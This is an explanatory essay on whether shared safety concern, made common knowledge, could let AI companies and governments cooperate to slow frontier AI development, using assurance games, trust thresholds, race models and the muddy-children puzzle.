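# Common knowledge of shared safety concern and cooperation among AI companies and governments

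## The claim and the background it needs

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Some writers on AI governance, the study of how companies and states should manage artificial intelligence, use this idea to explain why the builders of the most capable AI models race one another while warning of the dangers. They argue that each company or government might accept delay and extra care if the others did the same, but none is sure that the others share its worry, so all of them press ahead. If they are right, part of the remedy is for the parties to learn that they share this worry and to see one another learn it.

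At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, for example, Demis Hassabis, who led the AI company Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of its rival Anthropic, said he would prefer that too. On another panel, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and every country joined, and he answered, "I think so." Shakeel Hashim reported in Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* that Hassabis said a pause would require international collaboration, and Amodei said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Both leaders indicated that their companies would slow down if the others did, but neither offered to go first.

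### Who would have to cooperate, and on what

An AI actor is either a company that builds the most capable models or a government able to steer or limit such companies. At the end of 2026, the most important companies are American: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which compete with Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese developers are close behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that they usually lead Chinese developers by half a year to a year or less. With gaps that small, a company that stops for a few months can lose its place.

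Several of these companies have now publicly called for slower AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports further appeals from their leaders on 30 November: Amodei asked the US Congress for binding rules, OpenAI's founders asked for shared limits on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and Hassabis backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. Governments are less united. The White House had the companies sign a voluntary accord in September, but David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can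 afford to follow.

These actors can cooperate without stopping. The least demanding way is for companies to share what they learn about safety, or about their own progress. OpenAI has begun to publish how its models advance on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although competitors can use the figures. Common tests are more demanding. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI all wanted outsiders to examine the most capable models before release, and Hassabis had proposed a standards body to run such tests across the industry. Incident alerts are warnings that one actor sends the others when a system misbehaves. The United States and China took steps towards a hotline for them in September. Amodei's proposed principles for American law include a duty to report serious incidents publicly, according to the summary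 in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

A joint slowdown is the most demanding form of cooperation. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out its requirements in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Several well-resourced companies, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. No such agreement existed in August, when Siegler (2026) surveyed the industry in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, and none has been made since.

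These forms of cooperation differ in how much a company loses if others don't reciprocate. It loses little by publishing a safety finding and getting nothing back, but if it halts training while a rival continues in secret, it may give that rival the lead. Favaro and Clark note that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The amount of trust needed therefore depends heavily on the form of cooperation.

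### Players, choices and payoffs

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In the game below, the players are two companies, A and B, and each chooses either restraint (slowing down or taking costly care) or racing (pressing ahead at full speed). Each combination of choices gives each player a payoff, a number for how good that player considers the outcome. A payoff can reflect safety, reputation or the wish not to cause a disaster, as well as money. The numbers in the table are invented, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

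| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A combination of choices is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own choice. This game has two equilibria, leaving aside those in which players choose at random. If both companies restrain themselves, A's payoff would drop from 4 to 3 if it raced, so A gains nothing by switching, and neither does B. If both race, A's payoff would drop from 2 to 0 if it alone restrained itself, so again neither company gains by switching. Both companies prefer the first equilibrium but can still be stuck in the second. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt.

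Which equilibrium the companies reach depends on their beliefs as well as their payoffs. A will restrain itself if it thinks B is likely enough to do the same, and to judge that, A has to consider what B wants and what B expects A to do. So A may race even if it is worried about AI and knows that B is too, because it suspects that B sees A as a reckless competitor and will race in self-defence. Beliefs about what another actor believes are called higher-order beliefs, and they are why common knowledge matters here.

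Hashim described the executives' position as a prisoner's dilemma, which is a different game. The table would show a prisoner's dilemma if each 3 were a 5, because overtaking a restrained rival would then be the best outcome. A would do better by racing whatever B did, and nothing A learned about B's worries would give it a reason to stop. Hassabis's and Amodei's statements fit the original table better, if they were sincere, since both claimed to prefer a slowdown that others joined.

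Talk can change beliefs, but cheap talk, meaning statements that bind nobody and require the speaker to give up nothing, is worth little. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an opinion post by Tech Trenches, treats Anthropic's June 2026 offer to slow down if the other leading developers verifiably did so as cheap talk. It calls the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept" because one rival will always refuse. That criticism is too quick if applied to conditional promises in general, since other developers can at least learn from the stated conditions what would bring a promise into force. But it is a fair warning that a company with no concern about safety could have made the same offer without giving anything up.

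A costly signal is an act that an actor without the concern would lose too much by imitating. Anthropic's announcement that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks looks like one, and so does OpenAI's pause in training and evaluation in September, which OpenAI said came at a real competitive cost. But others must also be able to observe the signal, and the Tech Trenches post points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. The post also notes, in Anthropic's favor, that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus. The wording was much the same, but a lie in the prospectus would have had worse consequences because false statements there carry legal risk.

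### Four premises, and two readings

The claim that shared concern has to become common knowledge rests on four premises.

1. Enough AI actors hold the same safety concern.
2. Each of them prefers restraint if the others restrain themselves.
3. They misjudge one another's concern.
4. Making the concern common knowledge would let cooperation start.

The first premise depends on what "enough" and "same" mean. How many actors are enough depends on how long a slowdown has to last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so on his view no purely American agreement is enough. Whether the actors have the same worry depends on which worry is meant. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*,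 fear an AI so far beyond human understanding that nobody could control it even if its builders had given it the right aims. A Chinese official could have exactly that worry, but could hardly share Amodei's worry about authoritarian states building powerful AI first.

The second premise is less certain than the Davos exchange suggests. Favaro and Clark wrote in June that Anthropic would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Five months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. Only the first reason would no longer apply if everybody joined. A critical commentary, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier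 Essay*, therefore asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Until he answers, the safest reading is that he accepts the second premise for a slower pace and perhaps a short pause, but may reject it for anything longer.

The third premise is that AI actors misjudge one another's concern about safety. The simplest version, in which they haven't heard each other's concerns, no longer holds for the heads of the American companies. Amodei and Hassabis heard each other at Davos, and since September anyone has been able to read what their rivals fear. They could still misjudge one another if they take those statements for marketing. Misjudgement is more plausible where public and private positions differ. Axios reported in July that the Trump administration publicly resisted anything like a licensing agency for AI, while its officials conceded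 in private that a complete hands-off approach could not last. A foreign government that relied only on the public statements would underestimate the concern in Washington.

The third premise also leaves out companies' ignorance of each other's conduct. Altman and Brockman complain that they make weighty safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company may be certain that its rival is worried about safety and still not know whether the rival is cutting corners.

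That bears on the fourth premise. Fortune (2026), reporting on a letter that AI company employees published in July 2026, cited experts who said that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at once. Eleven weeks after the September declarations, the Axios article reported no new laws and no real enforcement. This may be evidence against the premise, since the concern was by then about as public as it could be. But the declarations may also have been cheap talk that created common knowledge only of what the leaders had said. Anthropic did, however, commit to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with access like that of its employees. OpenAI followed, although the critical commentary finds that the access falls short of the promise.

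The claim has a strong and a weak version, and people switch between them. The strong version is that cooperation cannot begin until the parties have common knowledge of their shared concern. The weak version is that common knowledge makes cooperation more likely or faster. One clear case of AI actors cooperating without common knowledge would refute the strong version, but testing the weak version requires comparing situations that differ in what the parties know about one another, because no single case could refute it.

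Even if all four premises are true, they do not establish the strong reading. They show that common knowledge would be enough to get worried and willing actors started, but leave open whether something else, such as a law, would also be enough. Suppose a statute fines every company that races, whether or not its rivals race too. The fine lowers both the 3 and the 2 in the table, and if it pushes the 2 below 0, a company will restrain itself whatever it thinks its rivals fear. Amodei himself says that only a legal mandate can ensure universal compliance. A defender of the strong reading can reply that somebody must first agree to pass the law, and that no legislature stands above the United States and China. That reply has force between states, but much less between companies under one government.

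### Where the claim comes from

The claim entered the discussion of AI companies in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI. The paper is historical background and has no bearing on how today's companies behave. It treated safety as a collective action problem, in which each party would gain if all took care but competition tempts each to take less. The three believed that many AI companies would prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society. Competition could still push such companies to spend too little on safety, for fear that someone else would reach the market first.

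They named five factors that make cooperation more likely. Four of them correspond to the four different numbers in the payoff table above, and the fifth corresponds to the probability A assigns to B showing restraint. A companion post, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gave examples from other industries.

| Factor | What it changes in the game | Example in OpenAI's post |
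|---|---|---|
| High trust | Raises the probability A gives to B's restraint | Companies disclose what they invest in safety |
| Shared upside | Raises the 4 for joint restraint | Fraud and risk staff from different firms meet to exchange methods |
| Low exposure | Raises the 0 for restraint alone | A European rule on lead-free solder, after which one firm's violation did the others little harm |
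| Low advantage | Lowers the 3 for racing past a restrained rival | A maker who departs from the USB standard sells a plug that fits few devices |
| Shared downside | Lowers the 2 for racing together | The nuclear industry founded a private regulator after the Three Mile Island accident |

From the factors, Askell and colleagues derived four strategies: correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, work together on research, open development to outside scrutiny, and reward high standards. Common knowledge belongs to the first. The companion post advises companies to make shared concerns about safety common knowledge, and it closes by calling for common knowledge that cooperation is in everyone's interest. These are different facts, since two companies could have common knowledge that both are worried while each suspects the other would rather win than cooperate. The advice about shared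 concerns relates to the first premise, and the closing line relates to the second, which is harder to establish. In both cases, Askell and colleagues held the weak reading, offering common knowledge as part of one of four strategies to improve the odds of cooperation.

They also acknowledge a limit to their analysis, which assumes that whoever develops a system first gains at least a moderate advantage. They cite work arguing that latecomers often do better. Where speed is worth little, companies have less reason to skimp on safety, whatever they believe about each other. For most of their argument, they treat companies as if only profit motivated them, in order to study a bad case, but they add that they do not find this plausible. They warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. This warning contains an early form of the third premise, since a firm that believes its rivals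 care only about profit will expect them to race, and will race itself.

In the 2019 companion post, Askell, Brundage and Jack Clark expected cooperation between states to become more important. In 2020, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues examined misunderstanding between countries and cultures as an obstacle to that cooperation. Clark also co-wrote Anthropic's June 2026 essay, which puts more emphasis on verification. In it, Anthropic says it would expect to slow down once it could check that the others had done so, and asks for the means to check.

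## When shared concern turns a race into a problem of trust

The second premise is that each AI actor prefers restraint if the others show it too. Concern alone does not guarantee that preference. Two companies may both be sincerely worried about AI and still want to race if the gain from overtaking a cautious rival outweighs the worry.

To find out how much concern is enough, we can modify the earlier game between companies A and B. We lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, and let x be the payoff to a company that races while its rival holds back.

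| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, x |
| A races | x, 0 | 1, 1 |

A company that hardly worries about AI sets x high. The more it fears that its own rushed system will cause a disaster, the lower it sets x, because a lead is worth little to a company that expects to lose control of what it builds.

### The trust threshold

Let q be the probability, in A's estimate, that B restrains itself. If A restrains itself, it gets 4 with probability q and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4q. If A races, it gets x with probability q and 1 with probability 1 − q, for an average of xq + 1 − q. A does at least as well by restraining itself when 4q ≥ xq + 1 − q, which simplifies to (5 − x)q ≥ 1.

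| Concern | x | Average from restraint | Average from racing | Restraint pays when | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 | 4q | 1 + 4q | never | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Moderate | 3 | 4q | 1 + 2q | q is at least 1/2 | Assurance game |
| Strong | 1 | 4q | 1 | q is at least 1/4 | Assurance game |

The trust threshold is the lowest q at which restraint is at least as good for A as racing. When concern is weak, there is no threshold, because racing brings A one point more than restraint whatever A believes about B. A threshold appears once x drops below 4, the payoff for joint restraint. At x = 3.9 it is 0.91, so A still needs to be nearly certain that B will show restraint. The threshold falls as A's concern grows.

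If x is 5 for both companies, learning of each other's worry changes nothing, even if x would have been 8 without that worry. In this game, knowing that they share the concern can lead the companies to cooperate only if the concern is strong enough to push x below 4.

Concern can also be so strong that trust stops mattering. The threshold is what A loses by restraining itself while B races (here 1 − 0), divided by the sum of that loss and what A gains by joining B in restraint instead of overtaking it (here 4 − x). In the earlier table, where joint racing paid 2, the same x of 3 gave a threshold of 2/3. If A feared joint racing so much that A's payoff from it fell below 0, A would hold back whatever B did. Learning about B's concern therefore matters in a middle range, where A would hold back if B did too, but not if B raced.

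Even there, A doesn't need to be certain about B, so cooperation may require less than common knowledge. Perhaps it requires only common p-belief, which replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least p" at every level.

### Six companies

A two-player model is too small, since there are six leading American companies alone. Suppose that a single company racing spoils joint restraint for everybody, so that A gets its payoff of 4 only if all five rivals hold back. With moderate concern, A then needs the probability that all five hold back to be at least 1/2. If A trusts each rival equally and treats their decisions as independent, it must believe that each will hold back with a probability of about 0.87, since 0.87⁵ is about 1/2.

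A company that sees an 80 percent chance that each rival will hold back would hold back itself in a two-player game. Against five such rivals, it sees only a 33 percent chance that nobody races, so it races too. With strong concern about safety, it needs about 76 percent confidence in each rival to hold back. The required confidence rises to 91 percent when concern is moderate and two Chinese developers are added.

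The calculation requires so much trust because it assumes that companies decide independently and that even one racer matters. Companies' decisions are rarely independent, since a law or a frightening accident would move all of them at once. If the five rivals were sure to stop or race together, A would need only a 1/2 chance that the group would stop. One racer also may not matter. If A can tolerate one among the five, it needs to trust each rival at only about 0.69, even if they decide independently. But the arithmetic does explain why executives who trust one another fairly well might still ask for a law.

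### A prize for one or a disaster for all

Which of these games are AI actors in? Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast of AI reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, thought a safety treaty was fanciful. He argued that governments that understand AI well enough to fear it will also understand that military and economic dominance is at stake. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes this argument along with one from the commentator Hunter Ash, who rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. Ash argues that a state can build a bomb without using it, and its enemy can fire back. But on safety advocates' account of AI's dangers, building the system is the same act as using it, so the loser cannot retaliate. Ash concludes that only someone who puts the probability of doom well above 50 percent should be willing to hold back.

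Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put this view into numbers to attack it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work.) They assign 4 to racing alone, 3 to joint restraint, 2 to joint racing and 0 to restraint alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, holds that racing is the better choice whatever others do. The paper cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands despite international talks on weapons. That is weak evidence about AI companies, because two countries at war with each other have little reason to prefer joint restraint.

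The essay replies to Ash by comparing the payoff from building superintelligence alone with the payoff of 0 that each side gets if nobody builds it. A side that builds it alone gains W if the system stays under control and loses D if it does not. If d is the probability of losing control, building alone is worth (1 − d)W − dD on average. Once d exceeds W/(W + D), that value falls below 0 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Ash's threshold of 50 percent is right only for someone who thinks doom is exactly as bad as victory is good. For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and the essay notes that Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of 10 percent or more.

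That calculation covers only what a side gains by racing against a rival that has stopped, so it doesn't depend on how bad losing would be. The trust threshold does. Suppose racing carries a 20 percent chance of doom, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and each side is equally likely to win if both race. The threshold is 0.44 if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 0.62 if losing is three times as bad. So Ash's fear of defeat does not turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make a rival harder to trust.

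W is the weak point, because nobody has measured how executives or heads of government weigh success against extinction. A commenter on the essay observes that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may value success as highly as their own life. Without knowing how leaders make this tradeoff, we can't tell from their stated probabilities of doom whether they would race.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman defend the shared-catastrophe view for states in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They start from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, nuclear-armed rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Progress fast enough to produce such an advantage would also leave little time to learn how to control the system, and whoever controlled it could overthrow their own government. *Superintelligence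 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A government that doubts AI could escape human control might still fear such a war.

Aschenbrenner and his critics agree that the prize and the danger grow together, but they disagree about which grows faster, and it is hard to tell from the available numbers. In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, joint restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing alone 2, joint racing 1 and restraint alone 0, so a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1/9 chance that its rival will too. But in another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it, with equally bad results, if the United States does not. The United States would therefore build it, unless it became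 more than 90 percent confident that China would hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the racers' table because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. They lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, the same as for joint restraint, and the payoff for joint racing to 1, and conclude that racing no longer dominates. Racing is no longer strictly dominant, but the tie puts the trust threshold at 1, so racing is better if a state has any doubt that its rival will show restraint, and it is never worse. Their better argument is that the rival's choice is not fixed, since a state that races may convince its rival that racing is necessary and so create the race it feared.

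### When the same worry leads to different choices

The dispute so far treats the players as alike. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let one state be ahead of the other. Each state chooses between racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, and pausing for full safety. A state that pauses can still win, but with worse odds, so their "pause" is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt. The most important quantity is the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe victory, which they assume is the same for both states.

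In their formulas, the outcome depends heavily on whether one state is ahead, and by how much. In a winner-take-all race where a lead counts for a lot, two level states both race if the cost is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face a problem of trust, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If the cost is 2 but one state has a lead so large that it would win nine times out of ten at equal effort, neither state's choice depends on its rival's. The leader pauses, and the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion.

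Both states in that example have the same level of concern, but knowing this would not help them, because that level is high enough for the leader to favor a pause and too low for the laggard. This is a serious problem for the claim about common knowledge wherever one side is clearly behind, as Chinese developers are usually thought to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that open letters, polls and the 2023 Bletchley summit show a rising sense of danger, which favors a pause. But concern would have to rise enough for the laggard to favor one too, and they leave for future work the case where the two sides hold different beliefs about the danger.

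An actor may also prefer joint racing to joint restraint. When both players have this preference, game theorists call the game Deadlock, and trust does not produce restraint. Amodei's statement that stopping AI development would be undesirable suggests such a preference about a long halt, though he supports a slower pace. The type of game also depends on what the actors are deciding. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on strategic scenarios, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as assurance games. The same two companies might face a problem of trust when deciding whether to adopt common safety tests, but a prisoner's dilemma when deciding whether to pause training.

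### What the race models say about information

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a simple formal model of the contrast between the two games. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c when AGI arrives. A country that accelerates while the other does not has an expected gain g, which is the increase in its chance of being first times the extra value of being first rather than second. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if g exceeds c and in an assurance game if c exceeds g.

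The payoffs imply a trust threshold of g divided by c. A country does better by holding back only if the probability that its rival will also hold back is above this threshold. Suppose a country at the baseline pace has a 1/4 chance of beating an accelerating rival, and coming first is worth 8 more than coming second. Accelerating against a slow rival raises the chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4, so g is 2. If the cost c is 1, both countries accelerate. If it is 4, the threshold is 1/2, and if it is 8, the threshold is 1/4. The threshold never reaches zero, because one country's acceleration imposes the whole cost on both, so holding back avoids none of it once the rival has accelerated.

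Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favor acceleration until coordination rests on common knowledge of the global risks. Their model does not test that conclusion, because it gives both countries the same information and view of the risks from the start, so it cannot show what happens when they misjudge each other. Root (2026) reaches a similar result about payoffs in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, where adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

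An older model seems to be evidence against sharing any information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Their formulas give these results for two teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, with a maximum capability of 2.

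| What each team knows | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0 |
| Only its own capability | 1/3 |
| Every team's capability | 5/12 |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety a little improves that chance too little to justify the added danger, so both teams stay fully safe. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety because it would probably lose otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leader gives up just enough safety to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. Armstrong and colleagues found that complete ignorance was never more dangerous than the alternatives. Public knowledge could be safer than private knowledge only where the teams' enmity was low and capability mattered little compared with risk-taking.

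This finding concerns information about rivals' capabilities. Every team in the model already knows what the others want, since all share the same enmity and the same view of disaster. From a rival's capability, a team learns how much safety it has to sacrifice to win, while from a rival's concern it learns whether that rival would rather not compete on those terms. In the game with x, if A believes B's x is 5, A can rule out restraint by B. Learning that B's x is really 3 raises A's estimate of the chance of restraint above zero. The model's finding about capability does not apply to information about concern, but the model does not show that sharing such information is safe.

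In practice the two kinds of news are hard to separate. For example, a company that proves it has stopped a training run also reveals how far the run had got. But Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust when the teams need an agreement.

Later models suggest that not every race is a dilemma. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers bear a cost that unsafe ones avoid, and they move more slowly. Its follow-up, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), found a conflict between individual and group benefit in only one of the model's three regions. The other two had no such conflict for trust or regulation to resolve.

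In a game by Domingos and Han, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends to more than two companies, whether joint safety is better for the players can depend on how far ahead they look. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, but unsafe moves build up a risk that the company loses everything at the end. The race lasts nine rounds on average. Under the payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players only 1, so each round taken alone is a Deadlock. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 reduced by the risk of ruin. Joint safety is therefore better once that risk passes about 13 percent, which a company that judged each release separately would miss. However, a reckless company in this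 game ruins only itself, so the experiment bears more on caution than on fear of a common disaster.

### Repeated play

The best objection to the claim that only strong concern makes cooperation possible is that companies and governments meet more than once. Even if concern is weak, with x at 5, there may be an even chance of another round after each one. A company can then follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger, under which it restrains itself until the other races and then races in every later round. Adding up the expected payoffs over all rounds gives a new table.

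| | B follows the rule | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| A follows the rule | 8, 8 | 1, 6 |
| A always races | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game with a trust threshold of 1/3. Neither company has become more worried about AI, but the prospect of future rounds now makes a company worse off if it overtakes a restrained rival, as concern did before. The objection therefore shows that a prisoner's dilemma doesn't make cooperation hopeless.

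Repeated interaction is a weaker basis for cooperation in AI development than it looks. If both sides know which round is the last, they will race in it, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Abraham and colleagues point out that the arrival of AGI would end the game, and their model gives it some chance of arriving in any round. When that chance is very small, cooperation can last if both sides earn more in the meantime by developing slowly than they would if both accelerated. That earnings condition is hard to meet for companies whose income depends on new models. Dasdan goes further and denies that AI development meets the conditions for lasting cooperation, which he lists as patient players, endless repetition and perfectly observable actions.

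With the payoffs in the table, cooperation doesn't require perfect observation. A company that cheats once gains 1 immediately. If its rival finds out, the cheater loses 3 in every later round. Each round has an even chance of being followed by another, so the cheater can expect one later round on average. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if the chance of discovery is at least 1/3. But a company that can hide a training run until it has won faces no later rounds, so the threat of losses in them doesn't deter it.

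Repeated play thus changes what A needs to know. A has to find out what B did soon enough to respond. It also has to believe that B cares about later rounds and will answer restraint with restraint, and private doubts about B's motives can undermine that belief. None of this requires B to be afraid of AI. A company could know everything about its rival's fears and still not know whether the rival raced last month, which is what grim trigger depends on.

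## Knowing, knowing that others know, and common knowledge

Company A may race even though it knows that company B is also worried about safety, because A suspects that B sees A as a reckless competitor. Removing that suspicion isn't always enough. Suppose A learns that B knows of its concern, but thinks B is unaware that A has learned this. A would then think that B still expects it to race out of suspicion and will therefore race, so A would race too. The same doubt can arise at each higher level, with the same result.

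Mutual knowledge is the lowest of these levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who arrive in class, each knowing that the instructor will be late. Each of them may think that nobody else knows. Once a student mentions it aloud, they all know that they all know, and so on up. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, wrote these levels with an operator E, for "everyone in the group knows". For a fact F:

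| Level | Symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual knowledge | E(F) | Everyone knows F |
| Second level | E²(F) = E(E(F)) | Everyone knows that everyone knows F |
| Level k + 1 | Eᵏ⁺¹(F) = E(Eᵏ(F)) | Everyone knows that level k holds |
| Common knowledge | C(F) = E(F) and E²(F) and E³(F) and so on | Every level holds |

Each row implies the rows above it, but not the rows below. Only true things count as known.

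Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge in a 1967 technical report. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in his book *Convention* (1969), where he used common knowledge to explain how people settle on conventions such as the meanings of words. Stephen Schiffer (1972) stated the endless chain of "i knows that j knows" in formal logic, and Aumann brought the idea into statistics and economics in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge", because what a group takes for granted in this way may be false.

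### The muddy children

In a group of children, k have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The children reason perfectly, tell the truth and answer at the same time. They all answer no for the first k − 1 rounds, and the muddy children answer yes in round k.

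If two or more children are muddy, every child can already see mud on somebody, so the father's announcement tells them nothing new about their foreheads, but it still changes what they do. If only Alice and Bob are muddy, each sees mud on the other and answers no to the first question. Alice then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have concluded from the announcement that he was muddy. Since Bob answered no, she must be muddy too. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer yes to the second question. With three muddy children, each of the three expects the other two to answer yes to the second question if only those two are muddy. When they don't, each knows that he or she is muddy too.

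Without the announcement, the children would keep answering no forever. A lone muddy child would see only clean foreheads and could not tell that its own was muddy, so it would answer no. Bob would therefore answer no whether or not Alice was clean, and she would learn nothing from his answer. Alice and Bob both know that somebody is muddy, but Alice doesn't know that Bob knows, because he would see no mud if she were clean. Halpern and Moses extend the argument to any number of children. Before the father speaks, k muddy children have k − 1 levels of knowledge that somebody is muddy, but they need k levels to work out that they are muddy themselves.

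Aumann's definition turns this kind of reasoning into a procedure. We list every possible situation and, for each person, group the situations they cannot tell apart. These groups are the person's partition. Before the announcement, Alice and Bob have the following partitions.

| True situation | What Alice considers possible | What Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| Both muddy | Both, only Bob | Both, only Alice |
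| Only Alice muddy | Only Alice, neither | Both, only Alice |
| Only Bob muddy | Both, only Bob | Only Bob, neither |
| Neither muddy | Only Alice, neither | Only Bob, neither |

A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every situation that can be reached from the true one by a chain of steps, each leading to a situation that someone in the previous one considers possible. When both children are muddy, Alice considers it possible that only Bob is, and if only Bob were, he would consider it possible that neither is. The chain therefore reaches "neither muddy", so it isn't common knowledge that somebody is muddy, even though both children can see that somebody is. The father's announcement removes the last row, in which neither is muddy. Both children then answer no, which removes the two middle rows, because a lone muddy child would have answered yes. Only the first row, in which both are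 muddy, is left.

Aumann used his definition to prove that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. On his assumptions, if two companies have different estimates of the probability of catastrophe and those estimates are common knowledge, the companies must have started from different probabilities. But they don't need equal estimates to have common knowledge of a shared concern. For example, it could be common knowledge that both estimates are above 5 percent, while neither company knows the other's exact figure.

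### Public events and private messages

Nobody can think through an endless list of levels, so Halpern and Moses also define common knowledge without one, as C(F) = E(F and C(F)). F is common knowledge when everyone knows both that F is true and that F is common knowledge. C(F) appears on both sides because it is the unknown in the equation, and a solution to such an equation is called a fixed point. The equation has other solutions, including a contradiction. Common knowledge is the greatest fixed point, which means that every other solution implies it.

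Lewis explained how a fact F can become common knowledge. People need an event that they all know has happened and that shows each of them that the others know it too. If each can infer F from the event, and knows that the others reason the same way, F becomes common knowledge. The levels above the first follow logically from the event, so nobody has to work through them one by one.

In the strict sense, which goes back to Milgrom (1981), a public event is one that cannot happen without everyone knowing it. When such an event happens, everyone can therefore conclude that everyone knows it happened, that everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without limit.

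A private message doesn't reveal who else has received it. Halpern and Moses point out that if the father had told each child in secret that somebody was muddy, it would not have helped at all. In a more ordinary example from Geurts (2024), Betty e-mails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately sends Barney the same message. Both men now know, but neither knows that the other does. If she addresses one e-mail to both of them, each can see that the other has been told.

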